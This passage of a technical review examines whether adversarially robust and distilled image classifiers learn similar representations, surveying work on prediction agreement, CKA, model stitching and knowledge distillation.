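If robust networks were nearly the same, they should make nearly the same predictions, but Klabunde and colleagues found that average agreement on ordinary images fell as ε rose. Comparing the full output probabilities with the Jensen-Shannon divergence didn't show convergence either, and the scores became more spread out. On inverted images, however, predictions became more similar as robustness increased, for both ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

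Part of the fall in agreement could come from lower accuracy, since two networks that make more mistakes have more chances to disagree. For networks with accuracies a and b that add up to at least 1, agreement must lie between

$$a+b-1\quad\text{and}\quad 1-|a-b|$$

Two networks agree least when they are right on the same images as rarely as possible and never make the same mistake. They agree most when their correct answers overlap as much as possible and they make the same mistake whenever both are wrong. If their correct answers were statistically independent, agreement on a task with 1,000 classes would be close to ab, the product of their accuracies, because two wrong answers would rarely match.

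The table applies these formulas to the clean accuracies of the ImageNet networks ResNet-50 and VGG-16.

| | Ordinary (ε = 0) | Robust (ε = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of ResNet-50 and VGG-16 | 75.8%, 73.7% | 62.8%, 56.8% |
| Lowest possible agreement | 49% | 20% |
| Agreement if independent | 56% | 36% |
| Highest possible agreement | 98% | 94% |

Klabunde and colleagues argue that lower accuracy doesn't force the robust networks to disagree more, since the highest possible agreement hardly changes. Observed agreement was well below that maximum. But the agreement expected from independent networks falls by 20 percentage points, so observed agreement could fall somewhat even as the networks become more alike and less accurate.

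They also report that agreement rose relative to the range between the lowest and highest possible values. They give this finding little weight because the lowest value requires an unlikely pattern of errors. Their results rule out the strict form of the hypothesis, in which robust networks are interchangeable, but are weaker evidence that robustness makes networks less alike.

### Do the representations explain the disagreement?

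Klabunde and colleagues investigated why the ImageNet networks trained at ε = 3 disagree. One possibility was that two networks represent a group of images very differently despite a high overall similarity score. If so, their representations should be less similar for the images on which they disagree.

The researchers therefore computed similarity separately for images on which the networks agreed and images on which they disagreed. CKA, Procrustes and RTD gave higher similarity for the images with different predictions. Jaccard gave slightly lower similarity for them, but the medians differed by less than one neighbour out of ten. The researchers conclude that the representations can't account for the large differences in predictions.

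The higher scores for images on which the networks disagreed may be partly an artefact of group size. CKA's upward bias is larger in small samples, so it inflates the smaller group's score more. For example, if the networks disagreed on 3,000 of 10,000 images, the formula for unrelated random matrices with 2,048 columns gives a bias of 0.41 for the disagreements and 0.23 for the rest. The bias should be smaller for real activations, but it would still be in the same direction.

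Networks with similar representations can also make different predictions when an image lies near the boundary between two classes, because a small difference in representation can change the predicted class. Images on which networks disagree probably include many such cases, so a high similarity score on these images is less surprising.

### Retraining the classifier raises agreement

The remaining suspect was the final classifier, the linear layer that turns the last hidden representation into scores for each class. Klabunde and colleagues tested it as follows:

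1. Take the robust ImageNet networks and remove their classifiers.
2. Keep the rest of each network's weights fixed.
3. Train a new linear classifier from random weights on the ordinary ImageNet training images, for 30 epochs.
4. Compare the predictions of the resulting networks on ordinary images.

The retrained networks agreed with each other more often than the original robust networks or ordinary networks did. The exception was a group of pairs involving ResNet-18, whose new classifier performed poorly. The increase is more notable because the new classifiers were less accurate than the old ones, which would normally reduce agreement.

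We would expect some increase because training a linear classifier on a fixed representation with the usual loss is a convex problem, so different starting weights don't lead to different local optima. The new classifier can also compensate for any invertible linear transformation of the representation, as in Gupta and colleagues' proof. Retraining therefore tests whether two representations support the same linear decisions, even if their neurons don't match.

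Klabunde and colleagues suggest that the original classifiers disagreed because a network's early layers tend to settle before its later ones. The classifiers would then receive similar representations only near the end of training and would not have time to converge.

Another explanation is that the original classifiers learned from adversarial images and the new ones from clean images. The networks lost some robustness with the new classifiers, so the change in training data matters. Retraining the classifiers on adversarial images would separate the two explanations. The team also retrained classifiers only for robust networks. If retraining increased agreement between ordinary networks just as much, the gain would be weak evidence about robust representations in particular.

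### Other architectures and training methods

These experiments compare convolutional networks, mostly trained with the same type of adversarial training. Newer results extend the evidence to transformers and other training methods, but with different measures.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, compared ordinary and robust versions of four ImageNet classifiers: the convolutional networks ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, and the transformers ViT and Swin. For every pixel, they recorded whether a small increase in its value would raise the network's loss, lower it or hardly affect it. The resulting maps were consistently similar between robust networks, but had almost nothing in common if either network in a pair was ordinary. Two networks need more than a shared focus on the same part of the image to produce similar maps, because the pixels'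 effects must also have the same sign. Robust transformers and robust convolutional networks therefore seem to respond to some of the same features, although the maps aren't a direct comparison of hidden representations.

Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026), in *Beyond Activation Alignment*, studied ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training, standard adversarial training, TRADES or MART. They measured how strongly the last hidden representation responds to small, smooth deformations of an image:

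$$G=\mathbb{E}_x\big[J(x)^\top J(x)\big]$$

J(x) contains the derivatives of the representation with respect to 32 kinds of deformation. For a combination of deformations v, $v^\top G v$ is the average squared response. Subtracting one group's average G from another's shows which combinations affect the two groups most differently. The researchers then tested whether these combinations separated the groups on new images and new networks.

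The ordinary networks were easy to separate from each robust group, with scores of 0.99 to 1.22. Networks given standard adversarial training differed much less from those trained with TRADES, with a score of 0.28, and differed little from those trained with MART. By this measure, the robust networks respond to small deformations in similar ways. Nanda and colleagues found a STIR of only about 0.5 between the same three methods, but STIR starts from random pixels and allows much larger changes. Networks may therefore respond similarly to images close to a photograph but differ on images further from it.

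Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, found clearer differences between training methods in 45 small networks trained on handwritten digits. Attacks moved the representations furthest in networks trained against an ℓ∞ attack, and least in those trained against the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the full budget in one step. But at the same nominal ε, the ℓ∞ attack lowered the accuracy of ordinary networks by 5.5 percentage points, and the fast gradient sign method lowered it by 23.2. The differences in geometry may therefore reflect how demanding the training was.

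### Why might robust networks converge?

Robust networks may learn similar representations because they represent fewer features. Ordinary networks can store more features in a layer than it has neurons by letting the features overlap, which is called superposition. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) finds that adversarially trained models have less superposition and discard more features. With fewer features, two representations may have fewer ways to differ, but they would converge only if the networks also kept the same features.

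Shared training data is another explanation. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* finds that models become more similar when they share more data or more of the task, most clearly in vision and classification. Klabunde and colleagues always compare networks trained on the same data and task, so their results can't show how much robustness alone contributes to convergence. Nanda and colleagues provide some evidence that shared data isn't the whole explanation, since adversarial training also raised STIR between networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

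A comparison with image generators seems to be a harder test, because generators have a very different objective. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) compared robust CIFAR-10 classifiers with a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. The more robust classifiers tended to have representations more like the diffusion model's. But they also tended to have higher clean accuracy, and many had trained on large numbers of synthetic images. Either factor could explain the trend.

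### What remains of the hypothesis

Convolutional networks trained to resist ℓ2 attacks rely on more similar input features as their robustness increases. Their representations of ordinary images become more similar on ImageNet, but not consistently on other datasets, and their predictions don't converge. This evidence supports a narrower hypothesis than the title of Jones and colleagues' paper suggests. A finding about the features one robust network uses may apply to others, but researchers still have to check each one.

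A better test on CIFAR-10 would train several copies of each architecture from different seeds, compare networks with similar clean and robust accuracy, and use a debiased version of CKA. If robust networks with different architectures were at least as similar to each other as two copies of one architecture, the case for convergence would be much stronger. Training the networks on separate sets of images would show how much of the similarity comes from shared data.

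For vision transformers, researchers could apply the same four measures, image inversion and the retrained-classifier test to the robust models that Wang and colleagues used. For language models, they could build on the work in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026). *Representational Simplicity* trains ordinary and adversarially robust versions of GPT-2 Small from one checkpoint and matches their ability to identify the indirect object of a sentence. These models begin with the same representation, so to test convergence, researchers would need to repeat the training from several independently trained models and measure whether the robust versions end up more similar to each other than the ordinary ones do.

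## Can the layers of a robust and a non-robust network be joined?

Two networks may rely on similar features but represent them so differently that neither can use the other's representations. Model stitching tests for this by joining the front layers of one trained network to the back layers of another and measuring how well the combined network performs.

### How stitching works

Let f be the network that supplies the front, up to layer l, and g the network that supplies the back, from the next layer on. Both keep their weights fixed. Between them goes a small map T, the only part that trains:

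$$h(x)=g_{>l}\big(T(f_{\le l}(x))\big),\qquad \min_T\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(h(x),\,y)\big]$$

A convolutional layer produces a grid of positions, each with the same number of channels. T is usually a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) to the channels at every position. T can mix channels but can't combine different parts of the image. In a ResNet-18, T has 4,160 parameters after the first block and 262,656 after the last, while the whole network has about 11 million.

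The map T has to be weak, because a powerful one could learn the task by itself. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, tested this by using an untrained network as the front. Accuracy dropped sharply, especially when they joined the networks at a late layer, so T can't make up for an untrained front.

Balogh and Jelasity (2023), in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, added an adversarial version of the objective:

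$$\min_T\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[(1-\alpha)\,L(h(x),\,y)+\alpha\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(h(x+\delta),\,y)\Big]$$

Here α is the share of adversarial examples in training. The attack changes the input image and targets the whole stitched network.

### Clean accuracy survives at every layer

Balogh and Jelasity's main experiments used ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. Two robust networks had clean accuracies of 84.6% and 80.2% and robust accuracies of 56.7% and 52.1%. Two ordinary networks had clean accuracies of 90.7% and 93.7% and a robust accuracy of 0%. The researchers joined pairs of networks after each of the eight residual blocks and ran every experiment three times.

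They measured robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 with a fast version of AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. The two robust networks score about one percentage point higher on this version than on the full one.

When the map was trained for clean accuracy, every combination of networks could be joined at every position. The stitched network's clean accuracy fell between those of the two original networks, or above both if they were robust. Stitched networks with an ordinary front lost their robust accuracy if the join came after the first few layers. Those with a robust front and an ordinary back kept robust accuracy only if the join was near the output.

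Robustness also vanished when Balogh and Jelasity joined two robust networks in the first half. This does not show that the two networks represent robust features differently, because robustness also dropped when the researchers cut a robust network in two and joined it to itself. The representations on either side of that cut are identical, so a map that changed nothing would have preserved both clean and robust accuracy. Training the map for clean accuracy instead raised clean accuracy at almost every layer and substantially lowered robust accuracy, even when the map started out as the identity.

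A small affine map is therefore enough to increase accuracy while reducing robustness. A loss of robustness after training the map only for accuracy doesn't show that two representations are incompatible, since the training itself may have caused the loss. A fair test has to train the map for robustness too.

### Training the map against attacks

With the adversarial objective, two robust networks joined well at every layer and kept both accuracies. When at least one network was ordinary, the results depended heavily on where the networks were joined. The table gives the results for α = 0.5.

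| Front | Back | Joined near the input | Joined near the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | Robust | keeps both accuracies | keeps both accuracies |
| Robust | Ordinary | loses robustness and some clean accuracy | keeps both accuracies of the front |
| Ordinary | Robust | keeps clean accuracy and some robustness | keeps only clean accuracy |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | loses some clean accuracy, no real robustness | keeps only clean accuracy |

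Training on adversarial examples alone (α = 1) made the difficult cases worse. The stitched network often put most images in a single class. A network that always predicts the same class has a robust accuracy of 10% on a balanced ten-class dataset, because no attack can change its answer. Someone who looked only at robust accuracy could therefore think it was slightly robust. Balogh and Jelasity detected these failures by checking how often each network predicted its most common class.

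The researchers found similar patterns in ResNet-50, a Wide ResNet and another ResNet variant, and on three other datasets, although most of these extra results come from single runs.

### Why late layers are interchangeable

Balogh and Jelasity suggest that the late layers are easy to swap because they have already clustered the images by class. In two-dimensional plots of the activations, the clusters become clearer with depth in both robust and ordinary networks. Once the images form ten groups, the map only has to move each group to the region that the back of the other network assigns to that class. In a layer with hundreds of channels, an affine map can send ten cluster centres almost anywhere.

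This would also explain why the front determines whether the joined network stays robust. Cianfarani and colleagues found that an attack barely changes a robust network's representations until roughly the last ten layers, so the representation of an attacked image is probably still in the right cluster at the join. In an ordinary network, the attack has already changed the representation by that point, and a robust back receives one that looks like another class.

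If the late layers do little more than label clusters, a back trained on completely different images should also work. Balogh and Jelasity tested this with CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers that also has ten classes. They trained the map for clean accuracy on the front network's dataset. Joining the networks near the output preserved the front network's accuracy, so the last layers of a digit classifier could sort animals and vehicles. This worked better when the front network was robust.

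They also inverted images through a stitched network with six robust blocks and two ordinary ones. The recovered images were recognisable, perhaps more so than those from the fully robust network. Detailed information about the input had evidently passed through the ordinary blocks, even though entire ordinary networks are hard to invert.

The cross-task result supports the clustering explanation. But if a digit classifier's last layers can classify animals, then successful stitching near the output is weak evidence that two networks have learned the same features.

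### A working network may not be a match

The same problem can arise earlier in the network. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) trained 16 small ResNets on CIFAR-10 and joined every block of each one to every block of the others. Accuracy was high whenever the front ended at or beyond the relative depth where the back began, even if the two layers were far apart. They had expected high accuracy only for layers at similar depths. They suggested that the map might be "hacking" the back with activations that produce the right answer without resembling the ones it normally receives, but their test of this was inconclusive.

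Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, built cases in which the front cannot contain the information the back was trained to use. They trained one network to recognise plain patches of colour and another to recognise grey handwritten digits. They joined the colour network's front to the digit network's back and trained the map on colour patches. The digit network scored 99.0% on its own task, and the stitched network scored 100% on the colours at every position where the two were joined. Random noise also worked in place of the front, as long as it formed ten clusters.

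Bansal and colleagues' control doesn't detect this. An untrained network works poorly as the front part of a joined network because its activations don't separate the classes, whereas the colour patches and the noise are already separated by class.

Balogh and Jelasity returned to the problem in a later paper. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) compares maps trained on the task with maps fitted directly. A direct fit ignores the labels and the back's later layers. If A and B contain the two networks' activations for the same images, it looks for the matrix M that turns A into B with the least error:

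$$\min_M\lVert AM-B\rVert_F,\qquad M=A^{+}B$$

where A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A, so the solution takes one calculation and no gradient descent.

The paper uses ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers, all ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows how often the right layer was the most similar one according to each score. The right layer is the layer itself when the comparison is within one network, and the layer at the same depth when it is with another copy. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time for the ResNets and 8.3% for the transformers.

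| Score | ResNet, same network | ResNet, other copy | Transformer, same network | Transformer, other copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 100% | 96% | 100% | 35% |
| Stitched accuracy, task-trained map | 64% | 35% | 24% | 10% |
| Stitched accuracy, directly fitted map | 100% | 66% | 100% | 12% |
| Error of the direct fit | 100% | 93% | 100% | 25% |

Task-trained stitching often rated a layer as more similar to some other layer than to itself. To find out why, Balogh and Jelasity trained detectors to recognise activations that a layer doesn't normally produce. In most cases the detectors completely separated the task-trained map's output from normal activations, which is good evidence for the hacking hypothesis. Directly fitted maps, by contrast, produced normal-looking activations whenever they gave high accuracy.

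### What a failed join shows

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that task-trained stitching can still provide evidence that two representations are not similar. If the combined network fails even when the stitching map is free to solve the task without matching the representations, they probably don't fit. By this reasoning, the failures are the most informative results in their robustness experiments. They show that robust and ordinary networks differ in the middle layers, while the easy match near the output is much weaker evidence of similarity there.

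A join can also fail because the map was poorly trained. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) joined two large vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP2, after the second of 24 layers and tested them on satellite images. The joined model reached 25.1% when the map was trained on the task from a random start. It reached 51.7% when they first trained the map to reproduce the back network's final features and then trained it on the task. An early map may train poorly from a random start because the gradient has to pass through many fixed layers to reach it.

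Balogh and Jelasity's main robustness experiments also started from random maps, so a better starting point might recover some of the robustness lost at early joins. However, this may not be enough. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) started from a direct fit and still found that maps failed when trained on adversarial images to match an ordinary back network's predictions.

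Direct fitting has its own weakness, because it counts every error in the activations by size, whether or not the back of the joined network is sensitive to it. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) joined copies of a ResNet-20 trained from different seeds. Task-trained maps kept nearly all of the accuracy, while directly fitted ones lost most of it at several layers. Mai and colleagues also found that a tiny mismatch at an early join could grow into a large one by the last layer.

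Athanasiadis and colleagues try to make stitching a stricter test by training the map on inverted images, which the front represents almost exactly as it does ordinary photographs. The stitched network has to reproduce the responses of the back's original network to the same images. If that network is sensitive to changes that the front ignores, its responses to the inverted images are misleading, and a map trained on them works badly on ordinary photographs.

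When the front relied on a coloured pixel that revealed the class, agreement with the back's original network soon fell to chance, although standard stitching had rated the pair as similar in late layers. Robust and ordinary networks also appeared much less similar than under standard stitching. Pairs of robust networks agreed most, which fits the evidence that robust networks learn to rely on similar features. As with STIR, though, some of the disagreement may arise because the inverted images are unusual.

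### Why CKA and stitching disagree

Cianfarani and colleagues found low CKA between robust and ordinary networks throughout the heatmap, yet such networks can be joined at any layer without losing clean accuracy. Both results can be right. In the four-input example, the map that joins the networks can give the size neuron zero weight, so that neuron doesn't affect a cat-dog task, however much it lowers CKA.

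Unlike CKA, stitching depends only on whether the front layers contain the information one task needs, in a form that a simple map can pass on. The result can therefore change when the two networks swap places. Bansal and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch between CKA and stitching when they compared supervised and self-supervised networks. CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9, but joining the networks raised the error by at most about five percentage points.

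Csiszárik and colleagues deliberately produced the disagreement by joining a network to itself and training the map to lower the CKA between its input and output while keeping the network accurate. CKA fell below 0.7, and accuracy hardly changed. In their ordinary joins between different ResNets, CKA averaged 0.92.

The two measures are still related. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proves that kernel alignment, the quantity behind CKA, can bound the error after stitching. Close alignment therefore limits how large that error can be, but poor alignment doesn't mean that stitching will fail.

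For robust accuracy, CKA and stitching agree better in the early and middle layers. Cianfarani and colleagues found that the representations of attacked images in robust and ordinary networks diverge right after the first layer, and networks joined at early or middle layers mostly lose their robustness. Near the output the two measures disagree again, because a network whose earlier layers are robust and whose last layers are ordinary stays robust despite the low CKA.

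## Does a distilled image classifier reproduce its teacher's representations?

Most of the networks compared so far learned independently. A distilled student learns to imitate its teacher's outputs, so its hidden layers might also end up more similar to the teacher's than an unrelated network's would. A high similarity score alone isn't enough to show this, because separately trained networks can also score highly. For example, two of Nanda and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-18s had a CKA of 0.97.

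What we need to know is how much distillation adds:

$$\Delta=\mathrm{CKA}(\text{distilled student},\ \text{teacher})-\mathrm{CKA}(\text{label-trained student},\ \text{teacher})$$

The label-trained student is the control. It has the same architecture as the distilled student and trains on the same images, but it learns only from the correct labels.

### Students often miss the teacher's predictions

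Doubts about distillation began with comparisons of students' and teachers' outputs. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured how often students choose the same class as their teachers on unseen inputs in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* To give the best chance of a match, they trained the students only on the teachers' probabilities, without the correct labels.

In an easy case, distillation produced a student whose predictions closely matched its teacher's. The teacher was a small network trained on only 200 handwritten digits. A student with the same architecture was trained on the teacher's outputs for all 60,000 MNIST training digits and up to 700,000 other handwritten characters, and the two agreed on over 99% of test images. But when the teacher and student were both ResNet-56s trained on CIFAR-100, agreement stayed below 80%, even with 50,000 synthetic images added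 to the student's training data. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 student agreed with its ResNet-50 teacher on 85.5% of images.

These figures also need a control, because two accurate networks often agree however they were trained. Stanton and colleagues therefore trained a second student on the outputs of an unrelated teacher. This second student often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as the first teacher's own student did.

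The student's limited capacity can't be the main reason for the low fidelity, since students with the same architecture as their teachers also had low fidelity. Doubling the student's depth raised agreement by only 2 to 3 percentage points. More varied training images didn't help much. The best augmentation method reached 86% agreement with a teacher ensemble of five networks, compared with 84.5% for ordinary flips and crops.

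Stanton and colleagues identify optimization as a key problem. Their students often failed to match the teacher even on the images they trained on. A ResNet-20 student agreed with an identical teacher on 79% of its training images after 300 epochs and 83.3% after 5,000. Yet a perfect solution existed, namely the teacher's own weights. The researchers tried starting students part of the way there:

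$$\theta_s=\lambda\,\theta_t+(1-\lambda)\,\theta_r$$

Here θ_t is the teacher's final weights and θ_r is a set of random weights. With λ at 0.25 or below, training reached a worse solution and the student disagreed with the teacher on many images. With λ at 0.375 or above, agreement rose to nearly 100%. The student could therefore represent the teacher's function, but gradient descent from an ordinary starting point didn't find it.

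Stanton and colleagues also computed CKA between the ResNet-20 students and their teachers. They found values of 0.94, 0.93 and 0.89 in the network's three stages, although the students and teachers agreed on only 77.2% of test images. Giving the student the same starting weights as the teacher raised CKA by about 0.01 and left agreement unchanged. A student can therefore have high CKA with its teacher but low fidelity. We can't tell whether distillation produced the high CKA, because this comparison doesn't include a student trained on labels.

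### Matching outputs can change the hidden layers

*What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (Ojha, Li and colleagues, 2022) included that control. The researchers expected that a student imitating its teacher at one layer would also become more similar to it in earlier layers. The teacher was a ResNet-50 and the students were ResNet-18s, all trained on ImageNet. One student matched the teacher's output probabilities, and another matched its activations after the second of four stages, using a small trained map to make up for the difference in width. Both also learned from the correct labels. The researchers then passed 100 validation images through the networks and compared seven layers at roughly corresponding depths.

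Both distilled students were closer to the teacher than the label-trained student, and output matching had the larger effect. Accuracy followed the same order, at 70.0% for the label-trained student, 70.6% with intermediate matching and 71.0% with output matching. The result fits the researchers' hypothesis. Every hidden layer comes before the output, whereas a student that matches an intermediate layer can still differ from the teacher in later layers. But according to *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026), minimizing the standard loss, KL divergence, does not significantly bound representational similarity, so it doesn't guarantee that the student will become this close to the teacher.

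With only 100 images, small-sample bias probably inflates all of these CKA scores, which makes their absolute values hard to interpret. The bias should be similar for the distilled and label-trained students, which have the same architecture, so it probably doesn't explain the difference between their scores.

A behavioural test supports the CKA result. Ojha and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on images with randomly altered colours, then distilled it into ResNet-18s that saw only normal colours. They measured how often each network kept its prediction when an image's colours changed.

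| Network | Same prediction after a colour change |
|---|---|
| Colour-trained ResNet-50 teacher | 92.5% |
| Label-trained ResNet-18 | 71.3% |
| ResNet-18, intermediate layer matched | 72.2% |
| ResNet-18, outputs matched | 82.1% |
| ResNet-18, outputs of an ordinary ResNet-50 matched | 74.0% |

The last row shows that most of the improvement from output matching depended on what this particular teacher had learned. As with CKA, matching the outputs had more effect than matching an intermediate layer.

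### When the architectures differ

When the teacher was instead Swin-tiny, a small vision transformer, and the student was still a ResNet-18, both the distilled and the label-trained student had low CKA with the teacher. Their scores were very similar except at the output. Ojha and colleagues attribute the low similarity to the networks' different inductive biases, which lead them to learn the task differently. Distillation still improved the student's accuracy.

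Distilling Swin-tiny into ResNet-18 also transferred little colour invariance. Under a fairly strong colour change, the label-trained ResNet-18 kept its prediction for 60.8% of images. Distillation raised this to 75.3% with the colour-trained ResNet-50 as the teacher, but only to 62.5% with Swin-tiny.

*Distilling a Geospatial Foundation Model into Compact Surface-Water Segmenters* (Schmalstieg, Müller and Samek, 2026) studies a more extreme case, in which the teacher is a 300-million-parameter transformer that marks water in satellite images. The main student has 0.7 million parameters and combines convolutions with a simplified form of attention. The highest CKA between any teacher layer and any student layer was 0.784 for a student trained on labels and 0.794 with output matching. It reached 0.810 with a method that adds temporary branches at several depths, each of which predicts the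 teacher's output. These increases are small, although the main student matched the teacher's accuracy on three of four test sets.

### Distillation matters most when data are scarce

Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, varied the amount of training data. They trained pairs of students with the same architecture and settings, one on the teacher's outputs and the other on correct labels. Each pair used a fixed fraction of the amount of data the teacher had used, and they repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

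Distillation helped far more when the student had little data. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-100, including that of a student trained with label smoothing, which assigns every wrong class the same small probability in the training labels.

| Share of the data | Correct labels | Smoothed labels | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.4% | 12.9% | 22.2% |
| 10% | 35.4% | 35.7% | 60.8% |
| 20% | 53.2% | 53.7% | 69.9% |
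| 40% | 65.7% | 66.3% | 74.4% |
| 100% | 74.4% | 74.9% | 76.5% |

The distilled student did as well with 40% of the data as the label-trained student did with all of it. Smoothing the labels added less than one percentage point at every dataset size, so softer targets can't explain this result. The teacher's probabilities must carry useful information about how the classes relate.

The pattern was similar in the last hidden layer. On image datasets, the distilled student's CKA with the teacher was higher than the label-trained student's, and the difference was largest when data were scarce. Distilled students also resembled one another. Lanzillotta and colleagues trained three distilled and three label-trained students on the same small share of CIFAR-10, from three different starting points. Pairs of distilled students were significantly more similar than any other pairs.

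Ojha and colleagues reported in 2022 that output-based distillation led to representational alignment, although Lanzillotta and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had observed this before them. Their new findings are the effect of dataset size and the clustering of distilled students.

Distillation seems to bring the arrangement of the images closer to the teacher's without lining up individual neurons. When Lanzillotta and colleagues compared neurons in the same positions, the results varied between datasets. For ResNet-18, the average match with the teacher was 0.40 to 0.49 for distilled students and 0.51 to 0.52 for label-trained ones, whether or not they shared the teacher's starting weights. Distillation's effect on the arrangement seems strongest near the output, since a comparison that included every layer showed a similar trend but lower scores.

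The students' different accuracies complicate the comparison. With 10% of CIFAR-100, the distilled student classifies 60.8% of test images correctly and the label-trained student 35.4%. A network that has learned much less of the task will probably resemble a good teacher less, however it was trained. A fairer control would be a label-trained student with enough extra data to reach 60.8%, which would take between 20% and 40% of the dataset, according to the table. If the distilled student were still closer to the teacher, the teacher's outputs would have added something beyond higher accuracy. The clustering on CIFAR-10 is harder to attribute to accuracy alone, because distillation added only about five or six percentage points there with the same fractions of the data.

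### Language models showed a different pattern

Lanzillotta and colleagues also trained GPT-style language models on books. Distillation again improved predictions when data were scarce, but the distilled student often had lower CKA with the teacher than the student trained on labels did. They suggest that distillation may work through different mechanisms in language and image classification.

Model size could also explain the contrast. In the CKA comparisons on images, teacher and student always had the same architecture, whereas the language teacher had 336 million parameters and its student had 67 million. Lanzillotta and colleagues also trained pairs of language models of equal size, so computing CKA for those pairs would help separate the effects of language and size.

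### Do larger teachers make alignment harder?

Cho and Hariharan found in 2019 that a more accurate teacher can hurt a small student, according to *A Controlled Study of Feature-Based Knowledge Distillation Across Student Designs* (2026). In *When Better Teachers Don't Make Better Students* (2026), Tuchinda, Pengpun and colleagues looked for the reason in the representations of CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. They distilled image encoders of different sizes into ViT-T, a transformer with about 5.5 million parameters, then tested the student on ImageNet and, after connecting it to a language model, on questions about images.

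The table compares students of CLIP-ViT-B (86 million parameters) and CLIP-ViT-L (304 million). CKA is between the final layers of the student's and teacher's image encoders. (The ImageNet accuracies come from the paper's main results, because its CKA table repeats the average question-answering scores in that row.)

| Test | Student of ViT-B: score, CKA | Student of ViT-L: score, CKA |
|---|---|---|
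| ImageNet | 36.6%, 0.785 | 34.6%, 0.684 |
| GQA | 46.4%, 0.788 | 45.0%, 0.710 |
| CV-Bench 2D | 40.8%, 0.793 | 39.7%, 0.702 |
| ScienceQA | 53.0%, 0.929 | 52.5%, 0.902 |
| MMVP | 3.3%, 0.855 | 2.0%, 0.805 |

The student of the larger teacher scored lower and had a lower CKA on every test. Tuchinda and colleagues conclude that a large encoder develops a complex representation that a small student lacks the capacity to approximate.

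Their own experiments give reason to doubt this explanation. When they trained students of large teachers for 96 epochs instead of 32, both CKA and accuracy on ImageNet kept rising, and accuracy passed 40%. If the student's size had been the limit at 32 epochs, more training should not have brought it closer to the teacher. At least part of the gap came from too little training, perhaps because a larger teacher takes longer to imitate. This fits Stanton and colleagues' emphasis on optimization.

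The capacity explanation also implies that a larger teacher should hurt larger students less, but the evidence for this is mixed. Switching from the base to the large version of another teacher, DFN, lowered ImageNet accuracy by 2.1 percentage points for ViT-T, 1.9 for ConvNeXt-Tiny and 0.2 for Swin-Tiny. ConvNeXt-Tiny and Swin-Tiny are about the same size and much larger than ViT-T, so something other than size must matter.

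The comparison also lacks a ViT-T trained only on labels. Such a model might still be less similar to ViT-L than to ViT-B, in which case the lower CKA would reflect a difference between the teachers rather than a failure of distillation.

Tuchinda and colleagues also computed these scores specifically for cases in which the larger teacher produced the worse student, so the table can't show that low CKA generally goes with poor results. Some differences are also tiny. MMVP scores move in steps of 1/150, so the gap there comes from two items. During the longer training runs, the ratio of the student's MMVP score to its teacher's fluctuated between 0.36 and 1.12 while CKA hardly changed.

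### Does alignment cause the gain in accuracy?

Lanzillotta and colleagues found a strong correlation between a student's CKA with its teacher and the accuracy it gained from distillation, across temperatures and shares of the dataset. Scarce data could raise both, because a student with few labelled examples has more to learn from its teacher. When the researchers replaced the students' final classifiers with new ones trained on the full dataset, the distilled students kept their advantage. At least part of the gain must therefore come from the representations, though not necessarily from their resemblance to the teacher's.

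A student can become more accurate without its representations becoming more like its teacher's. The ResNet-18 that learned from Swin-tiny became more accurate, but its hidden layers did not become more similar to the teacher's. The distilled language models predicted text better even though their CKA was often lower.

A student can also become more like its teacher without becoming much more accurate. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, showed this for predictions. They trained ResNet-50 students of ResNet-50 teachers on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. One control learned from labels alone. Another kept the form of the distillation loss but replaced the teacher's probabilities with a uniform distribution, which contains no information about the image. The results depended on whether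 the teacher had trained with heavy data augmentation:

| Student | Ordinary teacher: disagreement, accuracy | Augmented teacher: disagreement, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Label-trained | 15.3%, 60.5% | 19.6%, 64.0% |
| Distilled | 15.1%, 60.5% | 13.6%, 64.2% |
| Uniform targets (best result) | 19.0%, 60.7% | 24.0%, 65.7% |

The ordinary teacher classified 99.98% of its training images correctly with a loss near zero, so its probabilities for them nearly matched the labels. This may be why its student was hardly closer to it than the control was. The augmented teacher fitted its training images less closely, and distillation from it clearly reduced the student's disagreement with it. The student's accuracy hardly changed, partly because it also learned many of the teacher's mistakes. With both teachers, the students trained on the uniform targets were the most accurate, although they disagreed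 with the teacher most.

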